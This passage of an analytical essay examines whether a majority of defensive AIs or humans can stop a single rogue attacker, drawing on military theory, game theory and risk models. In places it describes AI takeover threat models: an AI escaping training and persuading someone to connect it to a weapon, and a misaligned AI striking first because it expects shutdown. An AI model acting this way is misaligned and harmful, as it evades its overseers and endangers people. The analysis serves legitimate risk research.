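In these models, more defenders always help to some extent, which contradicts the broadest form of premise 2. But the majority has to grow with the number of points that need defending, and that number is large when a rogue can choose among many targets or methods.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and it is unclear what the points would be in such an attack. If they are all the agents an attacker might use, nobody knows how many there are, so defenders could not tell when they had covered them all. If they are the people an agent might infect, there are about eight billion, and one kind of protection may guard a person against many agents. A majority could protect people in this way long before it could prepare a separate remedy for every possible disease.

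### Taking territory and destroying what is on it

Most writing on the offense-defense balance is about conquest. Jervis says offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. An invader must cross open ground under fire, keep its supply lines working and then control a hostile population. Many of the defender's traditional advantages come from these tasks, and a rogue who only wants to destroy can skip them. The three-to-one rule therefore gives little reassurance about an engineered pandemic. Lohn reports that many people believe offense has the advantage in cyber conflict, though scholars have reached no consensus.

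Nuclear weapons can let a country destroy a rival that it could not conquer. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so offense is dominant by the standard of destruction. But Jervis concluded that the effect on two nuclear powers is much the same as if defense had the advantage, because neither can attack without being destroyed in return. This protection depends on the threat of retaliation, which does little to deter someone who does not fear it.

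A state may also gain from a conflict that stays limited, which changes how offense dominance affects its welfare. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off with a strong defensive advantage, which lets them keep the peace with few weapons. As the offensive advantage grows, their welfare falls at first and later partly recovers. The model does not imply a similar recovery when one side is a rogue who places no value on what the defenders would lose.

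The measure of success matters too. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's two models, breaches add up, so an attacker who acquires two zero days does twice as well as one who acquires one, and a commander who halves the number of breakthroughs has achieved something. In Bostrom's bio-doom, one release is enough to cause the catastrophe, so the defender must prevent every release. A contest success function for that case should define S as the probability of at least one catastrophic success, since the average number of successes would hide this difference.

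### Open combat favors the larger side

The optimists' intuition that good AIs would beat bad ones because there are more of them does have a respectable basis in military theory. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which everyone can see and shoot at everyone else. Each side then loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If X and Y are the sizes of the two forces, and x and y are the rates at which one member of each force puts enemies out of action, then

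dX/dt = −yY and dY/dt = −xX

It follows that xX² − yY² stays constant throughout the battle. A force's strength is therefore proportional to the quality of its fighters times the square of their number, hence the name "square law". The larger side benefits both from having more people shooting and from making its opponents divide their fire among more targets.

Suppose 1,000 defenders meet 100 rogues of equal quality. When the last rogue falls, √(1,000² − 100²), or about 995, defenders are left, so they have lost only about five. Each rogue would have to be a hundred times as effective as a defender to fight the defenders to a draw. If the two sides fought in one-on-one duels instead, with the extra defenders waiting their turn, the defenders would still win but would lose about 100. The advantage of numbers therefore depends on the defenders fighting at the same time.

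A battle between a known rogue AI and many defensive AIs might resemble the battles Lanchester modeled. LeCun's duel between two machines was a contest of this kind, and adding more defensive machines would strengthen his case. But the square law assumes that defenders can find the enemy and that the enemy has to fight them. If the defenders cannot see the rogues and fire at random into a large area, they score fewer hits when there are fewer rogues in it, which gives a small number of rogues an advantage. The law also doesn't apply to a rogue who avoids the defenders and attacks unprotected people.

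### Three ways of adding up protection

When a group protects itself against something other than an army in the open, the useful question is how the members' separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules in a 1983 article on public goods, meaning benefits that everyone shares whether or not they helped to pay for them:

- Summation: the group's protection is the sum of its members' efforts. People filling sandbags for one wall are an example.
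- Best shot: the group is as well protected as its most successful member makes it. If one laboratory finds a cure and shares it, the others' failures do not matter.
- Weakest link: the group is only as well protected as its least protected member.

Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest link with a round island that its inhabitants have divided into wedges. Each owner builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods everyone.

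A majority helps under summation, because twice as many equal contributors provide twice the protection. It also helps under best shot, though each new contributor adds less than the last. If each laboratory independently has a 10 percent chance of finding a cure, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent with ten laboratories and 88 percent with twenty.

Under the weakest-link rule, extra defenders can make matters worse if each adds another point to guard. Suppose each of 100 facilities has a 99 percent chance of keeping its dangerous material secure. If the facilities are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 percent, as with Manheim's hundred components. With 200 equally careful facilities, it rises to 87 percent because a thief has more places to try.

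Hirshleifer's own conclusion was more encouraging. He found that people leaving the work to others is a less serious problem under the weakest-link rule than under summation, because an islander who lets the dike decay knows that nobody else's dike will make up for it. But this incentive works only on people who want protection and can afford it. A rogue inside the group wants the flood, and a poor country may be unable to pay to protect its share of the coast.

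Rich islanders can pay to raise a poor neighbor's dike, so their greater wealth again helps protect the island. This is easiest when one defender's work protects many others. Lohn notes that defenders and targets are often different organizations, and that large technology companies repair software and share warnings on behalf of clients who could not afford skilled defenders. But the majority needs access as well as money, so it is much harder to secure a laboratory in a country that refuses inspectors.

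### The single domain theorem

In 2025 some writers on defensive AI turned the weakest-link idea into what they called the single domain theorem. It applies to an attacker who can choose between several domains, such as computer networks, biology and the manipulation of people. According to the theorem, the whole defense fails if offense beats defense in just one domain where victory is enough to take over the world. For example, securing every computer would not save a defender from an attacker who could take over the world through biology.

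This is hardly a theorem, since the word "enough" already contains the conclusion. The disagreement is over whether any one domain is enough and whether an attack can stay inside it. The theorem's proponents describe an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, and fires it. Such an attack has to get past computer security, human judgment and the controls on the weapon, and defenders could stop it at any of these stages.

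How much additional defenses help depends on whether an attack must pass all of them or only one. If an attack must pass three independent layers, each of which stops 90 percent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through. If the same three defenses guard three separate routes, the attacker needs to pass only one of them and has a 10 percent chance of success. If one route's defense stops only half of all attacks, the attacker can take that route and succeed half the time, however good the other defenses are. One argument that Lohn collected favors the defense because attackers must penetrate every layer, which applies to a single route. The argument that attackers need only one success is strongest when there are several routes.

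Defenders can therefore use the theorem to decide where extra numbers would help. Adding a layer of defense to the weakest route, or to a point that every route passes through, helps more than adding guards to a route that is already secure, which leaves the other routes as they were. The rule of law may limit how freely defenders can do this. A defensive AI that obeys the law cannot enter other people's computers or act across borders as it likes, and a police force usually has to wait until someone breaks the law or prepares to. So even if the defenders far outnumber the rogue, only a few of them may be allowed to act where it matters.

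### Copying the rogue's strategy

In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a more careful argument for relying on a majority. Its central idea, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equally good one. Suppose such an AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. The humans could form 99 groups, each as well equipped as the AI. If every group can copy the AI's strategy, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and humans together should keep about 99 percent of the influence.

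The argument is that if the AI invests its money well or settles new territory, humans can do the same, without having to guess its plan in advance or defeat it in battle. Christiano called this an assumption because it can fail in several ways, for instance if humans cannot build AI systems that compete equally well on their behalf.

The reasoning works best when the total amount of influence is fixed, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. A purely destructive rogue wants to cause damage rather than gain influence, and copying its strategy adds to the damage. If the rogue burns one field, 99 groups that copy it will burn 99 more. Defenders may be able to learn from the rogue's methods, as biologists study a disease in order to treat it. But they then need a countermeasure, and knowing how the attack works does not guarantee that one exists or will be ready in time.

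Shares of influence also don't measure how much an attack destroys, which is what matters here. Suppose a rogue with 1 percent of all resources launches an attack that destroys nine-tenths of everything, including nine-tenths of its own resources. The rogue still has 1 percent of what remains, and everyone else still has 99 percent. The majority has kept its share, as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts, even though the attack was a catastrophe.

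The assumption is more useful when the rogue wants to rule. Such a rogue needs factories, allies and territory that are still worth having, and the majority can compete for all of them. That is a reason to keep resources out of a rogue's hands, but people who fear an engineered pandemic worry about an attacker who may need very few resources.

### Whether technology has changed the balance before

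Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues that people who expect AI to upset the balance between offense and defense bear the burden of proof, because technology has rarely changed it much. The death rate from war varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013, but he sees almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing power has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable increase in biological attacks.

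He suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore also makes each side harder to defend.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that deaths in conflict do not measure the offense-defense balance. The number of deaths also depends on how often states fight, how many soldiers they can mobilize and how much they will sacrifice before giving up. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an enormous advantage on the Western Front, yet the slaughter was among the worst in history. Very few people may die even when offense has a strong advantage, as has happened between nuclear powers that were afraid to fight. By every measure from Jervis's to Garfinkel and Dafoe's, a death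 count is evidence about the balance only if we also know what each side invested.

The evidence from computing has a similar weakness. People put valuable things online only when they think they can protect them. If defense had been harder, there would have been less online banking and shopping to attack, and losses might still have been small relative to the value online. In encryption, the balance probably did shift a great deal. Breaking the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War was a contest between highly skilled teams, but today anyone can download encryption that even a major government is not known to be able to break directly. This shift favored defenders, so it counts against the view that technology always helps attackers, as well as the claim that the balance hardly moves.

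Tabarrok's history still has some value, because many people who extrapolated from cheaper computers and cheaper biology would have predicted far more destruction than has occurred. A forecast of sudden offense dominance therefore needs a mechanism as well as falling prices. But his explanation for the stability applies least to a single rogue. States and criminal gangs must defend what they have, while a person who expects to die in the attack has no conquests to hold and may have no use for a defense.

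## Surprise, first strikes and prepared defense

An attacker usually chooses when, where and how to attack, and the single-rogue objection relies heavily on that choice. Yet the Prussian general Clausewitz, in *On War* (1832), called defense the stronger form of war when both sides have equal means. If he was right about every kind of attack, a majority of defenders would have the advantage of defending as well as the advantage of numbers.

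### Clausewitz's case for defense

In the chapter *Offence and Defence*, Clausewitz's basic reason for considering defense easier than attack is that it is easier to preserve something than to acquire it. An attacker has to act to get what it wants, so the defender benefits whenever the attacker hesitates out of fear, laziness or mistaken judgment. Clausewitz wrote that the terrain also helps the defender more, because attackers have to approach in view along roads, while defenders can stay hidden almost until the decisive moment.

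He acknowledged that attackers can use surprise but thought defenders could use it more often. An attacker can surprise the whole opposing army once, at the start, while defenders who are ready to counterattack can surprise parts of the attacking army throughout the battle. In a whole campaign, he thought, one surprise may end the war, but only if the victim has made a serious and unusual mistake.

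Attackers also wear themselves out. Clausewitz's main example was Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. By his count, about 300,000 men set out in the central French force and 90,000 reached Moscow. Napoleon had left 13,000 behind for other duties. Clausewitz counted the other 197,000 as losses and attributed less than a third of them to battles.

Clausewitz argues in *On War* that commanders treat defense as the stronger form of war, since a weaker army almost never attacks while the stronger one stays on the defensive. A single rogue, however, attacks nearly everyone else despite being far weaker. Either the rogue is making a mistake or Clausewitz's reasons do not apply to the attack it has chosen.

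### Whether his reasons apply to pathogens and software

Delay helps defenders against a pathogen only until someone releases it. While a group is trying to make one, each month of delay gives everyone else time to improve vaccines and detection. After a release, delay helps the attacker. If cases double every week, a response that starts ten weeks late faces about a thousand times as many cases. Delay also helps an attacker who releases malicious software that spreads by itself. A hacker who needs weeks to explore a network is more like Clausewitz's invader, since each day gives the defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

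Defenders of a computer network have an advantage over most generals because they can design the ground they defend. They can decide which machines connect to each other, record the traffic between them and set up decoys. Defenders against a pathogen can't quickly redesign the human body. Immunity is a form of prepared defense, but an attacker who can choose among pathogens will avoid those to which people are already immune.

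Defenders can rely least on the attacker's exhaustion. Napoleon's army shrank because it had to feed itself and guard its route, but a pathogen reproduces in the people it infects, and software copies itself using almost no resources. An epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect, but usually too late for this to count as a defense. In a standard epidemic model, if each case infects three others when nobody is immune and people do not change their behavior, new infections begin to fall only when two-thirds of the population is immune, mostly from catching the disease.

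Counterattacks also lose much of their value, because arresting the person who released a pathogen does not cure anyone, whereas driving an army back ends the invasion. Clausewitz's case for defense therefore applies well to slow intrusions into computer networks but poorly to an epidemic that is already spreading.

### How defenders use what they have

In Clausewitz's history of tactics, attackers repeatedly learned to get around a method of defense, and defenders recovered their advantage by changing the method. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 2001 that the offense-defense balance depends more on how armies use their forces than on the technology they have. He thought the best defenses were usually deep, so that defenders could give up some ground while keeping reserves for a counterattack.

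Several of the following examples from the Second World War appear in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe. In 1940 France and Germany both had tanks, but France attached more of its tanks to infantry units, while Germany put nearly all of its armor in ten independent divisions that could race ahead and encircle the enemy. A year later, German encirclements helped inflict four million casualties on the Soviet army in six months, including three million prisoners. By 1943 the Soviets had learned to defend in depth, and they stopped the German offensive at Kursk. These cases support Biddle, but they do not isolate the effect of tactics, since Soviet weapons and production also changed between 1941 and 1943.

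If Biddle's argument carries over to other kinds of attack, a majority of defenders could still lose because they are poorly organized. Tests and vaccines are of little use if officials don't distribute them. The argument also applies to attackers, because a small group may obtain a dangerous technology and fail to use it effectively.

But defenders need time to learn. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe attribute the different fates of France and the Soviet Union largely to geography. Paris was close to the invaders, and France fell before its army could adapt. The Soviets had enough territory to survive early defeats while they adapted. If a rogue's first success would be irreversible, defenders would have to learn beforehand from exercises and smaller attacks.

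### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A state that would rather have peace may still attack because it fears what will happen if the other side goes first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who understand this danger could still fall victim to it. He compared them to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

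A small payoff matrix shows how this can happen. The numbers are invented, and higher ones are better. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 10, 10 | 0, 9 |
| A attacks | 9, 0 | 2, 2 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. If A is certain that B will wait, A gets 10 by waiting and 9 by attacking. If A is certain that B will attack, A gets nothing by waiting and 2 by attacking. In general, if B attacks with probability *p*, A can expect

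- 10(1 − *p*) from waiting
- 9(1 − *p*) + 2*p* from attacking

Waiting is better as long as *p* is below one-third. Suppose A sees a 20 percent chance that B will attack out of malice or by accident, so A should wait. But B may also be afraid of A. If A thinks even a peaceful B has a 20 percent chance of attacking out of fear, the total probability rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 percent. A now does slightly better by attacking, even though A wanted peace and B probably did too. If B can follow the same reasoning, B has more cause to be afraid, which makes waiting still more dangerous for A.

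### Weapons that survive a first strike

The temptation to strike first depends on how much of the other side's arsenal a surprise attack would destroy. Wohlstetter, who directed research on strategic airpower at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that, contrary to common belief, two nuclear arsenals do not automatically deter each other. In his view, forces can deter an attack only if they can survive it, receive the order to retaliate, reach the enemy's territory, get past its defenses and destroy their targets. A surprise attack could destroy bombers parked close together on a few known bases, however many there were.

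Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* that this way of counting can reverse the usual case for disarmament. Suppose a state needs ten surviving missiles to deter its rival, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 20 missiles, an all-out attack leaves ten on average, which is barely enough. If both have 200, it leaves 100, and the attacker would need about 880 missiles to reduce the 200 to ten. If a treaty cut both arsenals to ten, an all-out attack would leave only five on average, which could make a first strike more tempting.

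Second-strike capability is the assured ability to retaliate after an attack. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability by the mid-1960s, and that this stabilized the Cold War. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more toward striking Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. Submarines did the most to make retaliation secure, because hardly anyone thought an attacker could find and destroy them all at once.

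Other methods had drawbacks. The United States briefly kept nuclear bombers in the air at all times, which was expensive and increased the risk of an accident or an unauthorized attack. A state could also put missiles in hardened silos, but if it built enough to be sure of retaliating, it might also be able to destroy its rival's missiles in a first strike, which would make the rival less secure.

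Secure retaliation changes the payoff matrix by making any attack ruinous for both sides. Suppose every outcome in which someone attacks is now worth 1 to each of them. A gets 1 by attacking, whatever B does. A gets 10 by waiting if B also waits, and 1 if B attacks. Waiting is never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that B will wait, so A's fear of B no longer gives A a reason to attack. A state with secure retaliatory forces also does not have to respond immediately when its warning system raises a false alarm. Schelling discusses this advantage in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*.

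Bostrom's example of a Type-2a vulnerability, "safe first strike", is a Cold War without these protections. He imagines that missile submarines are easy to track, so states cannot hide their weapons at sea. Warheads are so fragile that one explosion can destroy others much farther away than it could in reality, which makes dispersing and hardening them less useful. Missile launches are very hard to detect, so a state cannot fire back before the attack arrives. Whoever struck first would then escape almost unharmed, or might believe so, since planners at the time largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter. Bostrom thinks mutual fear could easily lead to all-out war in such a world.

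He also considers a world in which new technology has made land or raw materials much more valuable, so that a state might launch a nuclear attack for profit as well as out of fear.

### Why an intermediate offensive advantage is worst for states

The model by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe puts fear and profit together. In its simplest version, two identical states decide at the same moment whether to attack, and a war eliminates the loser. The result depends on which side has the advantage in war and on whether it pays to attack a peaceful rival:

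| | Attacking a peaceful rival pays | Attacking a peaceful rival does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Offense has the advantage | Both attack | Both wait, or both attack out of fear |
| Defense has the advantage | One attacks and the other defends | Both wait |

Schelling's problem arises when offense has the advantage but peace is better than an unprovoked attack. The decision to attack depends on what the states believe. In August 1914, Germany and France launched offensives within days of each other because both wrongly thought attackers had the advantage.

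A fuller version lets the states choose how much to spend on arms. If the attacker has forces A and the defender has forces D, the attacker wins with probability

*m*A ÷ (*m*A + D)

where *m* is the offensive advantage. With equal forces, the attacker wins a quarter of the time if *m* is 1/3, half the time if it is 1 and three-quarters of the time if it is 3.

As *m* rises from a low level, each state has to spend more to deter the other. Germany's rearmament shows how heavy this burden can become, although Hitler was preparing for conquest rather than deterrence. Military spending rose from 1 percent of national product in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938, and many cities were rationing butter and meat in 1935. At some point, peace becomes so expensive that states prefer a war that would end the rivalry.

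Arms make the most difference near *m* = 1, where neither offense nor defense has the advantage. If two states are equally armed, an attacker who adds 10 percent raises its chance of victory from 50 to 52.4 percent. At *m* = 9, the same increase raises the chance only from 90 to 90.8 percent. States therefore arm most heavily for war when *m* is near 1. Wars also last longer there than when offense is strong. In the model, an operation ends in stalemate with probability 1 ÷ (*m* + 1), so a war takes two operations on average when *m* is 1, but only 1.1 when *m* is 10. Wars would last longest if defense had a strong advantage, but then neither state would have a reason to start one.

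States do worst when the balance is between strong defense and strong offense. A strong offensive advantage makes war more likely, but the war is smaller and shorter, and the winner no longer needs to arm against the loser. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe see this pattern in sixteenth-century Japan, where siege cannons and professional armies helped three warlords end more than a century of civil war.

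Their measure of welfare adds the two states together, so the winner's gains can offset the loser's elimination. The later recovery in welfare depends on the winner taking over a country that is still worth having. They also caution that governments have often overestimated the strength of offense. Germany in 1941, North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1980 all expected quick victories and got long wars.

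The recovery also disappears if war costs too much. In the simplest version, a state prefers peace even to an attack that is certain to succeed if

*c* > V/2 + δ(T + *a*)

Here *c* is the cost of war, V is the value of the issues in dispute, T is the value of ruling the loser's territory and *a* is the arms spending that victory would save. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. A peaceful state already has half of V, so winning would add only the other half.

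Bressler, Trager and Dafoe suggest that nuclear weapons may have made *c* so high for much of the world that new cyberweapons or AI-enabled weapons could favor the attacker without making war worthwhile. But this holds only if the attacker counts *c* as a loss.

### Why a rogue does not need a first-strike incentive

Bengio was referring to a rogue AI when he asked readers to think about lethal first strikes. A frightened government might also launch a nuclear first strike, but the two dangers have different causes. A first strike between rivals becomes likely when striking first offers an advantage, and almost any government in the same position might be tempted. A rogue may attack even if nobody threatens it and it has nothing to gain by going first.

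Bostrom explains the difference by the number of actors. If only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of actors with that ability would be little cause for alarm. With nine nuclear states, the chance that any of them would strike would be about nine in a million. The danger between states comes instead from incentives that could persuade ordinary leaders to strike first. If millions of people could make such a weapon, the same one-in-a-million rate would probably include at least one person who would use it.

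Secure retaliation removes the reward for striking first, but this may not deter a rogue who seeks neither safety nor profit. It also leaves cities exposed, since keeping missiles on a submarine protects only the missiles. Against a rogue who isn't deterred, people need a defense that protects the cities.

Some rogues do have ordinary incentives. A misaligned AI that expects its developers to shut it down, or a militant group that expects a raid, might attack for the same reason as a state with vulnerable missiles. Removing the threat to such an actor could remove its reason to attack, but leaving a dangerous actor alone is also risky.

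### Striking a suspected rogue early

If a catastrophe would be irreversible once it began, the defenders also have a reason to go first. States have already acted this way against suspected nuclear programs. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a site in Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet cyberattack damaged Iran's facility at Natanz. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, who attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, warn that war may become more likely while a country is building nuclear weapons, or has them but cannot yet retaliate reliably, because its enemies may want to strike before it can.

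Comparing only expected deaths would justify attacking on very little evidence. Suppose a strike would kill 1,000 people and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill a billion. The strike saves lives on average if the chance that the suspect would cause the catastrophe is more than one in a million. If defenders always struck at that threshold, all but one in a million of their targets would have been harmless. The comparison leaves out the risks that a mistaken attack would start a war and that bombing a laboratory would release what was inside.

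A policy of early strikes also gives suspects a reason to hide legitimate work, because being noticed becomes dangerous. A group that has a weapon but has not decided to use it may use it before a strike takes away the chance. The defenders would then have created the same mutual fear of attack that second-strike forces had reduced between states.

Having more defenders can make such errors more likely. Suppose 30 governments watch the same harmless laboratory, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of mistaking it for a weapons site. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 45 percent. If each government is free to strike on its own judgment, one mistake is enough to cause an attack. An agreement to check suspicions jointly before acting would lower the risk, though the checks would take time. Rivals could have reason to join. In discussing surprise attack, Schelling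 (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argued that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with its enemies. Protection that works without warning would also help, because defenders who expect to survive an attack can take longer to find out whether one is coming.

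## How risk adds up over many actors and attempts

Among 30 careful governments, one may launch a strike by mistake, and the same arithmetic applies to attackers. According to premise 3, at least one attack is likely to succeed when many actors make many attempts, even if each attempt will probably fail.

### One success in many attempts

An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

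1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 percent after ten attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then more slowly, because many of the later successes would come after a catastrophe has already happened.

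If each attempt independently has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success reaches one-half after about 0.69 ÷ *p* attempts, or 69 attempts if *p* is 1 percent. Reducing *p* to 0.1 percent raises that number to about 690, but a tenfold increase in attempts would cancel the gain. Defenders would have to keep *p* below about 1 in 2,850 to keep the total risk from 300 attempts below 10 percent.

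### Many steps in one attempt

Optimists can point out that each step an attack requires lowers its chance of success. Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe has to obtain the means, avoid arrest, make the weapon work and deliver it, and failure at any stage may end the attempt. If an attempt has ten independent steps and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of completing each, the attempt succeeds about 11 percent of the time. At 50 percent per step, it succeeds about 0.1 percent of the time.

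An attacker has to complete every step of an attempt, but only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt has an 11 percent chance, six attempts give roughly even odds of at least one success. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it takes about 700 attempts to reach the same odds.

If an attempt requires ten independent steps, raising the chance of success at each step from 50 to 80 percent makes the whole attempt about 110 times as likely to succeed. Help that makes every step somewhat easier can therefore be much more dangerous than its effect on any one step suggests. Defenders benefit in the same way from making every step somewhat harder.

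Requiring an attacker to complete ten difficult steps is a strong defense only if each failure sets the attacker back, for example by leading to an arrest or using up a scarce material. A patient group that can repeat a step unnoticed has much better odds. If each try works half the time and the group can try each step five times, it has a 97 percent chance of completing any one step and a 73 percent chance of completing all ten.

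The number of steps also affects who is most likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether many poorly equipped actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They assumed that powerful actors are rare but more likely to complete each step. Under these assumptions, a biological catastrophe would probably come from a powerful actor. But they also report that weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls.

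In a simplified example, ten strong actors complete each step of an attack 95 percent of the time, and 10,000 weak actors complete each step 30 percent of the time. Each actor makes one attempt. If the attack takes ten steps, the strong group can expect about six successes and the weak group 0.06. At six steps, both groups can expect about seven. At three steps, the weak group can expect 270 and the strong group fewer than nine. A technology that removes steps can therefore shift most of the risk from a few governments to thousands of individuals.

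### From attempts to catastrophes per year

To estimate how often catastrophes would occur, we also need to know how many people try and how many attempts the defenders stop. The expected number per year is

R = N · w · s · (1 − d) · (1 − c) · (1 − m)

The six factors are:

- N: the number of actors with access to the means.
- w: the share of them who try in a given year.
- s: the chance that an attempt would work technically if nobody interfered.
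- d: the chance that defenders stop it during preparation.
- c: the chance that they contain it after it begins.
- m: the chance that protection already in place keeps the damage below the level of a catastrophe.

Each probability applies to the attempts that have passed the earlier stages. The last three probabilities separate the defenses that Bengio's formula combines in P(D).

For illustration, let N be one million and w one in a million, so that one actor tries each year on average. Let s be 0.1, and let d, c and m each be 0.5. Then R is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0125, which is 1.25 percent a year. If attempts occur independently and the rate stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is 1 − e^(−RT). Over 50 years, that is 46 percent. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows which ones matter:

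| Change to the example | Expected catastrophes per year | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0125 | 46% |
| Half as many people try | 0.00625 | 27% |
| Ten times as many people have access | 0.125 | 99.8% |
| Ten times as many have access, and half the share try | 0.0625 | 96% |
| Ten times as many have access, and d, c and m rise to 77% | 0.012 | 46% |
| Ten times as many have access, and d, c and m rise to 90% | 0.001 | 5% |

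Defenders can offset a tenfold increase in access by raising all three defenses from 50 to 77 percent, or by raising one of them to 95 percent. Imperfect defenses are therefore worth having even when a single successful attack would cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, which seems to conflict with the formula, where halving w always halves the yearly rate. But when the rate is so high that catastrophe is almost certain, halving it barely changes the chance of catastrophe over 50 years. In the table, halving the rate lowers that chance from 99.8 to 96 percent in the high-access case, and from 46 to 27 percent in the original example. Many of the technologies in Bostrom's average resemble the high-access case, which helps explain his low estimate.

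### Estimates built from guesses

Nobody has measured all six factors for a catastrophic attack, and small changes in several of them can greatly alter the result. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses several methods to estimate the chance that biological weapons would cause human extinction, a stricter condition than a catastrophe, and its estimates vary widely.

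In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.02 percent a year.

Another method is to multiply a series of factors. Millett and Snyder-Beattie began with a published estimate that accidents in risky pathogen research in the United States had a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a pandemic. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed the United States does a quarter of such research. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". This gave a 0.0000016 to 0.00008 percent chance of existential catastrophe per year. The survey's figure is nearly 14,000 times the lower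 end of this range.

They also extrapolated from past attacks. In earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that killed ten times as many people was about a third as likely. If this pattern continued far beyond the recorded cases, about 14 in every million attacks would each kill more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks that large would lead to extinction, they estimated the annual risk of extinction at 0.00014 percent. The extrapolation is the weakest part of the estimate because most recorded attacks killed few or no people, and the pattern may not hold for an attack that could spread around the world by itself.

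Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that such uncertainty is no reason for comfort. Someone might be 90 percent sure that the yearly risk is one in a million but allow a 10 percent chance that it is one in a thousand. The average risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the more likely figure. They also acknowledge that their historical models leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons.

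### Sotos's model of how long civilizations last

The physician and military officer John Sotos concentrated on that possibility. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to know how long a civilization can last once many of its members are able to destroy it. His model has two quantities. E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and P is the chance per year that any one of them uses it. The chance that civilization survives for *y* years is

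C(*y*) = (1 − P)^(E*y*)

The median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. Sotos assumes that E and P stay constant, that the actors are independent and that the first use always ends civilization. E therefore counts only actors who could get past the available defenses. P includes accidents and foolishness as well as malice. E × P has the same role as R in the six-factor formula.

Sotos looked for a rough measure of E in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.5 million author names appeared on papers indexed under "genetic techniques", and almost 180,000 appeared on five or more. He treated these people as a pool who might be able to use a dangerous technique if someone discovered it, without claiming that all of them could start a pandemic. If discoveries raised E to 10,000 and P were one in ten million, civilization would have a 1 percent chance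 of ending within ten years.

A later essay, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), uses a P of one in a million. The median survival time is then 231 years with 3,000 capable actors, 23 years with 30,000 and 3.8 years with 180,000. The arithmetic is correct, but P is a guess, and publishing five papers is very different from being able to make and release a weapon. Civilization has survived the five years since the essay appeared, but this is only weak evidence against the most alarming case, because a civilization with a median survival time of 3.8 years has a 40 percent chance of lasting five.

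One unusually dangerous actor can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. Sotos considered a case in which an attack would cost a billion dollars, which 2,755 people and families could afford at the time. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the catastrophe, civilization's median survival time would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15 percent chance per year, it would fall to 4.2 years. A group average can easily obscure the risk from such a person. The most dangerous actor may also not be in the group yet, because someone could acquire the skills specifically to end civilization, as Sotos noted.

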